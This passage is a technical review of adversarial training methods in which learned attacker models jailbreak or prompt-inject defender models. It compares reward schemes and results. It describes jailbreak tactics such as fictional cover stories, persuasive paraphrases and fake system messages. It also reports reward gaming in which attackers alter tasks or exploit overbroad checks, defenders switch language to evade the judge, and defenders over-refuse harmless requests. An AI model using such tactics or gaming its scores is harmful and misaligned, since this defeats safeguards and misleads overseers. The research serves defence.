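The objection is a good one against reversing a quality score, like the one AdvGame's own judge gives, but it is much weaker against Self-RedTeam, which Paulus and colleagues use as their example of a zero-sum game. If WildGuard labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, Self-RedTeam's attacker gets −h − f, its worst possible result, when the defender answers a harmless prompt with gibberish. When the prompt is harmful, the attacker gets −h + f, which is a gain only if f is larger than h. Self-RedTeam's weakness is instead that its defender can lose little or nothing by writing nonsense.

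### Shared or separate weights

Liu and colleagues use one model as both attacker and defender partly to save memory, since a second model would either double the memory needed or force them to move weights on and off the processors. They also want to expose the model's own weaknesses, which an attacker that starts from the same weights is supposed to do. An external attacker might train the defender to resist only the kinds of attack which that attacker tends to produce.

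Paulus and colleagues object that sharing weights between the attacker and defender trains one model toward opposed goals, lets training for one role affect the other, and can produce an attacker that refuses to write attacks. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

In samples from the middle and later stages of Self-RedTeam's training, the attacker refused 25% of the time when the shared model was Llama 3.1 8B, but at most 0.11% of the time with three Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's existing tendency to over-refuse. AdvGame supports that explanation. Paulus and colleagues gave their attacker its own weights, but they also found that the ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks.

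Separate weights made the attacker's refusals easier to fix. Paulus and colleagues started the attacker from a copy of Llama with its refusals removed and left the defender as it was. Liu and colleagues also trained a copy with its refusals removed, but it had to serve as both attacker and defender, and it still refused 7% of the time as the attacker. The copy had complied with most harmful requests before training, so training it as a defender probably made it refuse more as an attacker.

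The argument that models able to write attacks are unsafe is harder to answer. Self-RedTeam produces a defender that has practised writing jailbreaks, and Liu and colleagues themselves recommend extra safeguards for it, including a system prompt that tells the model to refuse requests matching their attack template, classifiers that monitor its output, and restricted access to the weights. A developer who trains the attacker and defender as separate models can release only the defender. That defender may still be able to write attacks, but it hasn't been trained to.

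Separate models take more compute to train. A typical Self-RedTeam experiment took two to four hours on four H200 processors, while AdvGame used sixteen for up to 48 hours. Some of the difference probably comes from AdvGame's larger judge and its four replies per request. Neither paper compares systems that differ only in whether they share weights. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that scores replies one at a time, but the two also differ in the attacker's reward, so the comparison can't settle either dispute.

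### Combining several graded scores

AdvGRPO, built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, also has two models, but its rewards combine several scores between 0 and 1. When the defender is learning, the attacker first writes a disguised version of the deletion request. The defender earns 1 − A for its reply, where A is the judge's attack score. The defender receives the reading request unchanged and earns a helpfulness score H, which depends on whether the reply does what the user asked and how detailed it is.

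In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests. In AdvGRPO it disguises only harmful ones, so a defender could earn high rewards by refusing any prompt that looks disguised. It would then also refuse harmless requests that users happen to word oddly, and the harmless half of the training would not correct this because none of those prompts are disguised.

#### Multiplied sub-scores

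The attack score combines the judge's marks for relevance, harm and detail. The scoring scheme multiplies sub-scores, so the attacker earns little unless the reply is on topic and either harmful or detailed. In a simplified case with two sub-scores, a reply that gets 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for relevance has an average of 0.5 but a product of 0.09. With an average, the attacker could earn a moderate reward by provoking insults about civil servants when its goal was to obtain a deletion program.

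Multiplication can reward the defender for a harmful reply. Suppose the attacker drifts from asking for the deletion program to asking for a phishing email, and the defender writes the email. The reply is harmful but irrelevant to the original goal, so A is close to zero and the defender earns nearly full reward.

A separate prompt score, P, discourages such drift by rating the attacker's own text for faithfulness to the goal, use of the assigned strategy, and coherence. Without P, the attacker would get no direct feedback on its writing, because A depends only on the defender's reply. Attackers that reason before they write can also receive a reasoning score, T, which drops to zero if the attacker censors itself instead of committing to the task.

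Some simple rules override the judge. P drops to zero if the prompt contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which usually mean the attacker itself has started answering the harmful request. The defender's reward drops to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply are non-Latin when the goal is in English. Otherwise the defender might escape a bad score by switching to a language the judge handles poorly.

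AdvGRPO can also train attackers for multi-turn conversations. Each reply then gets its own attack score, and the conversation ends early if a score passes 0.9. Scoring each reply shows which message worked, but an innocent opening question gets little reward from A even if it helped a later message succeed. P partly offsets this because it covers the whole series of messages, including how well they escalate.

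#### Normalising each reward separately

In group relative policy optimisation, only differences within a group of attempts at the same request affect learning. If the system simply added A and P together, the score that varied more would dominate. AdvGRPO therefore standardises each score within the group before adding them:

z = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

It then takes a weighted sum of the z values and standardises the result again across the whole batch. Here is an example with four invented attacks on the same goal and equal weights:

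| Attack | A | P | Add the scores, then standardise | Standardise each score, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.12 | +2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.12 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.87 | 0 |

When the system adds the scores before standardising them, P barely matters, and attacks 1 and 2 receive almost the same credit. Standardising first makes P count as much as A, so a difference of 0.1 in P has the same influence as a difference of 0.8 in A. If that 0.1 is only noise in the judge's marking, the method amplifies it, and a successful attack gets no more credit than a failed one with slightly better prose. The developer can reduce this effect by giving P a lower weight.

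The change matters mostly for the attacker. Each of the defender's groups contains only harmful or only harmless requests, so the group uses a single score, 1 − A or H, and no other score can outweigh it.

#### Training the attacker first

Standardising rewards within groups also largely explains why the attacker gets a head start. If the attacker is weak, the defender resists every attempt, and every reply in the group earns a reward near 1. When the rewards in a group are identical, the system sets the learning signal to zero, because no reply was better than the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started from scratch, the defender dominated, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones.

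They therefore first train the attacker alone, against a fixed defender. Once the attacker sometimes succeeds, some replies to an attack are better than others, and the defender can learn from the difference. The two models then take turns training, switching every ten steps in the standard recipe.

### Attacks on agents with a task to finish

GPT-Red faces mainly defenders that act as agents, using tools to carry out a task. In this setting the reading request can be the user's task, and deletion can be the attacker's goal. Suppose a user asks an agent to write a program that reads public government files, and the agent searches the web for documentation. The attacker may rewrite one search result, and it has to get the agent to delete a directory on the user's computer. Wallace and colleagues describe a training loop with seven steps:

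1. The system samples an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses a place for the attack, such as that one search result, and a goal for the attacker. It also gives the attacker some background, such as the user's latest message.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The system discards the test runs.
4. Automatic checks establish whether the attack and environment are valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
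5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on working from that point.
6. The system computes rewards by rules specific to the environment.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender.

The checks in step 4 test whether a real attacker could have carried out the attack, unlike the faithfulness checks in the other systems. Someone who controls a web page can change its text but can't change how the agent's search tool works or edit the user's instruction files. Some environments also limit the length of the attack or require it to fit the format of the tool's normal output. Programs and language models both run these checks, so a language model's mistakes can still let an unrealistic attack through.

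The rewards in step 6 are typically asymmetric. The attacker is rewarded for reaching its goal with a valid attack, and the defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The defender succeeds if the agent ignores the planted instruction and delivers the program, and the attacker succeeds if the agent deletes the directory. If the agent stops work as soon as it sees the suspicious page, both fail, so the defender's reward can't be the attacker's score with its sign reversed.

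Asymmetric rewards also remove an incentive for sabotage. An attacker that gained whatever the defender lost could win by wiping the documentation the agent needed to write the program, which would be the agent equivalent of provoking gibberish. Wallace and colleagues also forbid sabotage directly in one type of environment, where the attacker replaces an image that the agent has retrieved. The new image must keep the facts and figures that the user's task requires.

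#### Program checks and rubrics

A program can check the results of some of GPT-Red's exercises. In one type of direct prompt injection, the developer's instructions forbid the defender to reveal a PIN, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message to try to extract it. A program decides who won by checking for a violation, though the rule it applies can still be badly written. The rewards for direct injections of this kind are often symmetric.

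A jailbreak can partly succeed. If the attacker steers a conversation about managing files towards the deletion program, the defender might refuse, describe the general idea, give half the code, or supply a finished tool. Wallace and colleagues use a rubric, a written marking scheme, to score how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving only safe help. Unlike a simple pass or fail, a graded score lets the attacker learn from partial successes, but it also gives the judge more opportunities to be wrong.

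Two filters reject jailbreaks that could earn a high score without being a realistic threat:

- **Attacks that already contain the harmful content.** An attacker could paste in a finished deletion program and ask the defender to translate its comments into French. The reply would contain a harmful program, but the user had it already.
- **Attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation.** This keeps the attacker from specialising in prompts that no ordinary user would write. It may also exclude GCG's strings of odd tokens, which a real attacker would be free to use.

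### The four designs side by side

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | One model in both roles | Two models that learn at the same time | Two models that learn in turns, after the attacker has trained alone | One attacker and a population of defenders |
| **Judge** | Classifier with three yes/no labels | Language model that compares two replies | Language model that gives several scores from 0 to 1 | Programs and language models, with a rubric for jailbreaks |
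| **Attacker's reward** | Reverse of the defender's, plus terms for format and faithfulness | Wins through compliance with harmful requests and deflection of harmless ones | Attack score A and prompt score P, with T for attackers that reason | Reward for reaching its goal with a valid attack, or the rubric score for a jailbreak |
| **Defender's reward for harmful requests or injections** | Highest for refusal | Wins through better deflection | 1 − A | Reward for resisting an injection and finishing the task, or for a low rubric score on a jailbreak |
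| **Use of harmless requests** | Attacker disguises half of them, and the defender earns most for answering | Attacker disguises them, and the more compliant reply wins | Defender sees them unchanged and earns H | They serve as the agent's own task |
| **Check on the attack** | Same harmful-or-harmless label as the original, with a bonus or penalty | Same meaning as the original, and an unfaithful prompt can't beat a faithful one | Faithfulness forms part of P | Realism and format, with zero reward for an invalid attack |

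## Controlled experiments comparing fixed and learned attackers

Systems with learned attackers also have new reward schemes, training algorithms and data, so the attacker may not be the reason a defender becomes more robust. A few experiments change the attacker and keep most of the training the same. Training against a fixed source of attacks can work well by itself.

### What fixed attacks achieve

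*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, the method that trains on GCG strings, along with the HarmBench benchmark and an initial comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models. The three parts of R2D2's loss make a safe refusal more likely, make a particular harmful reply less likely, and train the model on ordinary conversations. R2D2 protected the model against GCG better than any earlier defence had.

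The R2D2 model was much less resistant to some attacks other than GCG. *MIXAT* (2025) tested it on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. GCG succeeded on none of them, but human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 45% and persuasive paraphrases on 65%. A persuasive paraphrase gives the request a respectable purpose, for example by asking how an ethical hacker would test a database instead of how to attack one. The R2D2 model also answered only 34% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, compared with 99% for a closely related model without the defence.

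Xhonneux and colleagues trained four models, with two to seven billion parameters, against embedding attacks, which cut the computation about 300-fold. Each attack moves the embedding of a harmful request towards a chosen harmful reply in ten small steps, staying within a fixed distance of the original.

Training on altered embeddings generally made the models more robust to attacks made of words, even though most of those embeddings correspond to no actual text. One version of the small model Phi-3-mini resisted every attack tested. Another version of Phi-3-mini, and Mistral 7B, still often failed against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the replies. In a control run, the same fine-tuning without attacks didn't make the model Gemma more robust, which supports the view that the attacks were responsible for the improvement. A model's loss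 under embedding attacks also had a correlation of 0.99 with its loss under GCG, although the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the calculation used only four models.

#### How noisy the tests are

In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 model and on 10% against their own version of Zephyr 7B, which was trained on embedding attacks. *MIXAT* repeated the test on published copies of the two models and found the reverse ranking, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the Zephyr model. Both papers used 40 requests from HarmBench. Chance probably explains much of the disagreement, because PAIR samples its rewrites at random. Three runs of PAIR against the Zephyr model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, though results for very strong and very weak defenders were steadier. The difference between two defenders therefore has to be large for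 a single run on 40 requests to establish it, especially if the defenders are only moderately robust.

#### Combining paraphrases with embedding attacks

MixAT combines two kinds of fixed attack, persuasive paraphrases and embedding search. The search covers only the neighbourhood of its starting point, so MixAT starts it from a paraphrase in about half of the training batches and from the plain request in the rest. The paraphrases use 40 persuasion strategies.

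*MIXAT* measures robustness strictly. A request counts as broken if at least one of seven methods gets a harmful reply to it. The seven are the plain request, five automated attacks including PAIR and GCG, and jailbreaks that people had written. These are the results for Zephyr 7B:

| Training | Requests broken by at least one method | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Estimated training cost |
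|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Embedding attacks alone | 70.0% | 50.8% | $20 |
| Paraphrases alone | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

Training on either kind of attack alone helped little by this measure, but after training on the two combined, attacks succeeded on only six of the 40 requests. A variant that trained on both kinds without combining them in the same prompt was vulnerable on nine. The figures for harmless requests are less reliable. When the researchers trained MixAT with three random seeds, attacks succeeded on the same share of requests each time, but the share of XSTest requests the model answered ranged from 63% to 88%.

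MixAT can cause severe over-refusal. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded from 90% to 25%, but the model then answered only 40% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 98%. Still, MixAT costs about eleven dollars and protects against several attacks it doesn't train on, so it is a baseline that training against a learned attacker has to match.

#### Stored attacks against re-run attacks

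MixAT normally computes its embedding attacks against the current defender. In a static version, the researchers computed all the training attacks against the original model and reused them. The share of requests broken rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. (The paper's text and tables differ by one request in places.)

On Zephyr, the difference is four requests out of 40, which could easily be chance. The Llama difference of twelve requests is less likely to be chance, but some of it may reflect a difference in general willingness to answer, since the static model also answered more of the harmless requests (56% compared with 40%). The experiment supports attacking the current defender instead of a past one, but it isn't evidence for using a learned attacker, because re-run search also attacks the current defender.

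### Self-play against stored attacks

Liu and colleagues compared self-play to reinforcement learning on a stored set of attacks. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-14B and used the same batch settings. They ran each method with and without their extra training on ordinary replies. The table gives the ASR per test prompt. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") contains jailbreaks that people shared online.

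| Test | Original model | Stored attacks | Self-play | Stored attacks, with extra training | Self-play, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench jailbreaks | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| WildGuardTest jailbreaks | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

Self-play did better on every row except DAN with the extra training, where the two methods tied. Without the extra training, self-play was well ahead on DAN too, but that version had become much worse at conversation. Its replies won 21% of comparisons with GPT-4o's, against 37% for the original model and 38% for self-play with the extra training. A developer would therefore want the version with the extra training, where the benefit of self-play is smaller and less uniform.

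The defender trained on stored attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless during training, but it then failed on half of the WildJailbreak prompts. It seems to have overfit to the stored attacks, much like the defender in the earlier example that handles role-play and forged notices but not split requests.

Self-play and training on stored attacks differ in more than whether the attacks adapt, though. Self-play used 50% more training samples and took 44–48% longer. Once the extra training was included, the total times on Llama 3.1 8B were almost equal, at 3 hours 32 minutes for self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes for stored attacks, but the difference in samples remained. Self-play also trained the same weights to write attacks. Practice at writing jailbreaks might help a model to recognise them, or it might equally do harm, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

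The training requests also came from WildJailbreak, although the test uses a different part of the collection, in which the requests are disguised. Self-play had its largest advantage in percentage points on this test. Training on similar material may explain this, but the test also left the most room for improvement, because the original model failed on 74% of it.

Another limitation is that WildGuard, which rewarded both defenders in training, also scored some of the tests. If both defenders learned to give certain harmful replies because WildGuard misses them, those tests would miss them too.

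### Freezing the attacker

A closer test would let the attacker keep writing fresh prompts but stop it from learning to write better ones. Paulus and colleagues did this with AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B. Their "fixed" attacker learned to produce text in the correct format but got no reward for a successful jailbreak. The defender trained as usual. These are the ASRs per test prompt:

| Test | Original model | Defender trained against the frozen attacker | Defender trained against the learning attacker |
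|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

The frozen attacker alone produced 99% of the improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. But the learning attacker removed about half of the failures that remained on WildJailbreak and about a third of those on DAN. This reduction in remaining failures is the more relevant measure when attackers can search for whatever still works, while the share of total improvement is more relevant when they mostly reuse known jailbreaks. The learning attacker had little effect on usefulness, since the two defenders scored within a point of each other on tests of instruction-following and general conversation.

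This result also suggests that some of self-play's advantage over stored attacks in Liu and colleagues' experiment may have come simply from fresh rewrites of the requests, which a frozen attacker could also produce. Running Self-RedTeam with a frozen copy of the model as the attacker would test this.

AdvGame's comparison has some of the same weaknesses. The training requests again came from WildJailbreak, the models were small, and the published figures don't include the spread between runs. Shared judging errors are less likely to affect it, because a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge in training and GPT-4o scored the tests.

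Paulus and colleagues found that changing how AdvGame samples its prompts and replies during training reduced robustness more than freezing the attacker did. AdvGame normally samples them from slow-moving averages of the two models' recent weights. When they sampled from the latest weights instead, the ASR rose to 49.5% on WildJailbreak and to 19.9% on HarmBench. They suggest that using the latest weights makes each model overreact to recent changes in the other. A technical setting can therefore affect robustness several times as much as the choice between a frozen and a learning attacker, which makes it very hard to attribute differences between complete systems to their attackers.

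### Stronger and weaker learned attackers

Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't train a defender against a frozen attacker, but they did vary the strength of the learned one. With a Qwen2.5-7B defender, they used attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters:

| Test | Original defender | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ASR per prompt | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, ASR per prompt | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
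| DAN, ASR per prompt | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

Training against the larger attacker made the defender more robust, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. It may have become more cautious in general, as well as better at recognising attacks.

Each column for a trained defender comes from a single run. A separate experiment, with three random seeds for each version, shows how much such runs can vary. It removed one part of the training recipe at a time. The figures are average ASRs per prompt in percent, with standard deviations:

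| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| Rewards added before standardising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Models switch roles in training every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |

In the row where the attacker starts untrained, the defender was less robust on all three tests, as would be expected if it learns little from weak attacks. But the difference on WildJailbreak is about 10 percentage points, with a standard error also of about 10 from three runs of each version. The difference on HarmBench is about twice its standard error. The evidence favours training the attacker first but doesn't firmly establish that this helps.

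The gap between the two attacker sizes was 10.5 points on WildJailbreak. If single runs on that benchmark typically vary by 5.4 points, the difference between two runs of the same recipe will typically vary by about 7.6. The 1.7-point gap on DAN is well within the noise.

#### How weak an untrained attacker is

Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured how much training improves an attacker, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the target. An untrained Qwen2.5-14B model instructed to attack succeeded with a single prompt on 33% of HarmBench's goals, which rose to 79.5% after training against GPT-4.1. The trained attacker also succeeded on 61% to 69% of the goals against three models it had not trained against.

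Untrained attackers did poorly even when they no longer refused to write harmful prompts, so refusals alone don't explain their failures. With refusals removed, a Llama model succeeded on only 14% of the goals and Qwen2.5-14B on 25.5%. In conversations of up to five turns, the modified Qwen reached 55%, still well below the trained attacker's 91%.

This is hard to reconcile with AdvGame's result, where training against a frozen attacker gave the defender most of its robustness. One explanation is that a defender learns a lot from weak attacks as long as they sometimes succeed, and that strong attacks mainly help with the remaining failures. Another is that the benchmarks contain mostly familiar attacks, which a frozen attacker can imitate. A defender trained against a frozen attacker might do much worse against a strong attacker.

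#### Comparing figures across papers

Bullwinkel and colleagues list AdvGRPO's results beside figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame that they took from Paulus and colleagues. However, the two papers report different failure rates for Qwen2.5-7B before any safety training. On HarmBench, the model fails on 31.6% of prompts in the AdvGame paper and 18.8% in the AdvGRPO paper. On WildJailbreak, it fails on 69.6% and 85.9%, respectively. GPT-4o judged whether replies were harmful in the AdvGame tests, while the AdvGRPO tests used each benchmark's recommended classifier. A difference of a few points between the systems could therefore come from the scoring.

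### Frozen and learned attackers for prompt injection

Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on direct prompt injection before training GPT-Red at full scale. The attacker began as an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without safety restrictions, and the defender was a small model from the GPT-5 series. Programs determine the winner of these exercises, so judging errors are less likely to affect the results than in the jailbreak experiments.

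They compared three training opponents:

- a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt,
- a frozen model that could also test drafts on the defender and revise them,
- an attacker that learned through self-play.

The defender trained against the self-play attacker gained robustness fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests at the end of training. The comparison is especially useful because it includes a frozen attacker that can adapt within an attempt, which makes it a stronger baseline than a stored list of attacks. In a separate test, an attacker that revised its drafts succeeded on more cases than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

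However, the choice of tests may have favored self-play. The paper's later benchmarks for direct prompt injection include five sets of attacks that GPT-Red wrote and one external set. If the small experiments used the same benchmarks, a defender trained against a similar attacker would have had an advantage.

Wallace and colleagues also tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, which is evidence against the kind of cycling in which an attacker forgets old methods as it learns new ones. During training, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered as it found another. Crude attacks, such as a fake system message, appeared early, followed later by more elaborate ones, including text that imitates the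 defender's private reasoning.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at attacking that defender but did worse against other defenders. It was also more likely to settle on one style of attack.

### Attack diversity

Ma and colleagues argued that an attacker facing a fixed defender settles into a few patterns, and Liu and colleagues' results support this. They trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another through self-play, then used GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known jailbreak tactics. The attacker with the frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, a count that gives little weight to rare ones, was 1.9 with the frozen defender and 4.6 under self-play.

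The attacker with the frozen defender kept returning to "disinformation campaign" prompts, even when the starting request was about something else, and its rewrites became much less faithful to the original requests. Its reward encouraged it to keep reusing an approach that worked.

Liu and colleagues also argue that self-play finds more original attacks, citing the base model's *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. Perplexity was 24.74 for the self-play attacks, compared with 8.62 for the attacks on the frozen defender. This is weaker evidence than the count of tactics, since clumsy or incoherent text also has high perplexity.

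#### Whether variety produces better defenders

It is unclear how much varied attacks improve a defender's robustness, though they should give it broader practice. In one version of self-play, Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that both players normally do before writing, which produced the least varied attacker. With Qwen2.5-14B, the defender from this version was somewhat worse than the one trained with reasoning on WildJailbreak (an ASR per prompt of 30.8% versus 27.2%) and DAN (8.2% versus 4.0%), but slightly better on HarmBench (3.1% versus 4.6%). On WildJailbreak, it was still far better than the defender trained on stored attacks.

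With Llama 3.1 8B, the version without reasoning had a more obvious problem, as its defender answered only 53% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 94% for the full method. Variety may have helped the full method's defender tell suspicious requests from harmful ones, but so may its reasoning or extra training.

#### Narrowing despite co-training

An attacker can end up using only a few strategies even when the defender keeps learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attacker ended up using a narrow set of cover stories. They suspect this is why their defenders remained weak on DAN, whose jailbreaks use a different style. They also stopped training the defender once the attack score levelled off, because further training risked overfitting it to the attacker's few strategies.

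To study the narrowing, they trained attackers alone against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps and sampled eight attacks for each goal. Without any correction, the attacker almost always claimed to be writing a thriller or crime novel. They tried two remedies:

- **A bonus for less predictable openings.** The attacker received extra reward for randomness in its first five tokens when its overall randomness fell too low. It then also posed as a documentary maker, a consultant or a security trainer, but it still put every request inside a harmless-sounding fictional or professional setting. Its ASR fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A stronger bonus made it write incoherent text.
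- **Rebalanced updates.** This method adjusts how much each token affects the update, so that the model's overall randomness stays steady. The ASR was almost unchanged at 83.8%, and so was the reliance on novels.

Both remedies act on individual tokens, but it was the attacker's strategies that lacked variety. There are many ways to word the opening of a thriller, so an attacker can choose its words quite randomly and still tell the same kind of story. Once one strategy works reliably, the attacker earns no extra reward for finding a second. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, as Ma and colleagues had done with their novelty bonus, or giving the attacker several sets of instructions.

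Wallace and colleagues encouraged variety in another way, by training the attacker against many defenders, each robust to different attacks. In early experiments with one defender, their attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, the attacker had an incentive to probe its opponent for a particular weakness. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them.

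All nine defenders in that demonstration were frozen, so the variety in attacks came from the number of opponents, not from co-training. A developer who wants varied attacks might get them by using several older models as targets, without training those models further.

### Training cost and scale

Learned attackers are not necessarily expensive. These are the reported resources for models of roughly similar size:

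| Method | Defender's size | Processors and time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 7B | 8 A100s for 16 hours | 128 |
| Embedding attacks | 7B | 2 A100s for 6 hours 40 minutes | 13 |
| MixAT | 7B | 2 A100s for 4 hours | 8 |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 7B | 1 H200 for 16 hours | 16 |
| Self-RedTeam | 3B–14B | 4 H200s for 2–4 hours | 8–16 |
| AdvGame | 7B–8B | 16 H200s for up to 48 hours | Up to 768 |

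MixAT also ran on a single H200 in about two hours, so one H200 did the work of almost four A100s on that job. At that rough rate, Self-RedTeam would need about 30 to 60 A100-hours, several times MixAT's total but less than half of R2D2's.

Self-RedTeam can take less compute than R2D2 because a learned attacker does much of its searching during training. It can then write an attack in a single generation, while GCG starts a new search for every string. Using a shortened GCG search for 10% of MixAT's training mix raised the training time on one H200 from about two hours to 16. Self-play must still generate an attack and a reply for each rewritten request, and run the judge. AdvGRPO ran on four A100s, but it also relied on GPT-4.1 to score every exchange.

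Wallace and colleagues compared frozen and learned attackers in much smaller runs than GPT-Red's, so their comparison doesn't show how a frozen attacker would have done with GPT-Red's budget.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) explains that many attacks succeed more often with more computation, and that defenders can also spend more on adversarial training. Experiments with fixed budgets and a handful of model sizes therefore support only limited conclusions, because a larger model or a bigger budget on either side could change the success rate drastically. In image recognition, larger models and more training data improve robustness, but studies of this trend concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem.

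The comparisons with Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all used defenders with at most 14 billion parameters, and none varied the compute budget systematically. A better experiment would give the fixed and learned attackers equal computation at each of several budgets. The fixed attacker could use its share for more paraphrases, more queries to the defender or a longer search. If the learned attacker's advantage grew with the budget, that would be much stronger evidence for the advantage than a gap of a few points at a single budget.

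## Reports of attackers and defenders exploiting the score

A larger budget makes the attacker stronger, but it also gives both attacker and defender more chances to find exchanges that the judge scores incorrectly. Developers of co-training systems have reported several such exploits. In other cases, they added a rule to block an exploit but didn't report that any model had used it, which is weaker evidence that models exploit the score.

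| Who gains | What the model does | Flaw in the scoring or training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (GPT-Red) | Makes a harmless request that breaks a rule as the program applies it | The check is broader than the purpose of the rule | Developers call it a common trick |
| Attacker (GPT-Red) | Edits parts of the task that a real attacker couldn't reach | The outcome counts, however the attacker achieved it | Developers added checks |
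| Attacker (Self-RedTeam, fixed defender) | Replaces the original request with a different one | Success can be worth more than faithfulness | About 60% of rewrites were faithful |
| Attacker (AdvGRPO) | Writes the harmful answer itself | The attack score covers only the defender's reply | Developers call it a common failure |
| Attacker (AdvGRPO) | Writes incoherent text | The bonus for variety measures only randomness | Seen with a strong bonus |
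| Defender (AdvGRPO) | Switches to another language | The judge may handle that language poorly | Developers added a rule |
| Defender (several systems) | Refuses harmless requests that are built like jailbreaks | Training includes too few of them | Low scores on tests of harmless requests |

### A request to reply in Chinese

In one of GPT-Red's exercises, the developer's instructions tell the defender to keep a PIN and a password secret and never to output Unicode emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker, writing as the user, asks for a reply in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues explain that a Chinese reply fails the check run by the scoring program, which then records a successful attack.

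The defender only answered in the language the user asked for, and the attack does nothing to extract the PIN or the password. A developer who writes such a rule probably wants to keep out smiley faces, not Chinese. The program's verdict does have some basis, since Chinese characters aren't letters and some began as pictures.

This false alarm teaches both players something useless. The attacker earns its reward and learns to look for cases where the check doesn't match the rule, which is easier than getting the PIN. The defender loses reward for replying in Chinese. If some of its sampled replies are in English, training makes those more likely, and the defender learns to ignore what a Chinese-speaking user asked for. A developer could fix this check by listing the banned characters more carefully, but the attacker would then have a reason to look for another mismatch.

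The case shows that program checks, which are supposed to be the most reliable way to judge attacks, can consistently apply a rule that doesn't match what the developer meant. In another exercise, the attacker asks for a search pattern that would detect whether the PIN has leaked. A correct pattern has to contain the PIN, so providing one is a real leak. The program gives both attacks the same score, so the success rate doesn't show how many successes are real leaks.

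### Attackers that change the task

When Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam's attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker's success rate stayed high, but the share of its rewrites that got the same label (harmful or harmless) as the original request fell to about 60%.

The reward scheme suggests why. The attacker earns h + f when a harmful prompt gets a harmful answer. With a harmless prompt it can earn at most the difference between h and f, because a refusal gains f but loses h, and a harmful answer does the reverse. A faithful rewrite adds r, and an unfaithful one subtracts it. With the invented values h = f = 1 and r = 0.5, a faithful rewrite of a harmless prompt earns at most 0.5, while turning that prompt into a harmful one earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 if the defender complies. If the harmful version works reliably, the attacker earns more by switching whenever r is smaller than both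 h and f.

Half of the requests that the attacker rewrites are harmless. If it kept every harmful request harmful and made four-fifths of the harmless ones harmful, 60% of its rewrites would be faithful. The match doesn't prove that this happened, but the explanation is consistent with the attacker's tendency to write "disinformation campaign" prompts regardless of the original request.

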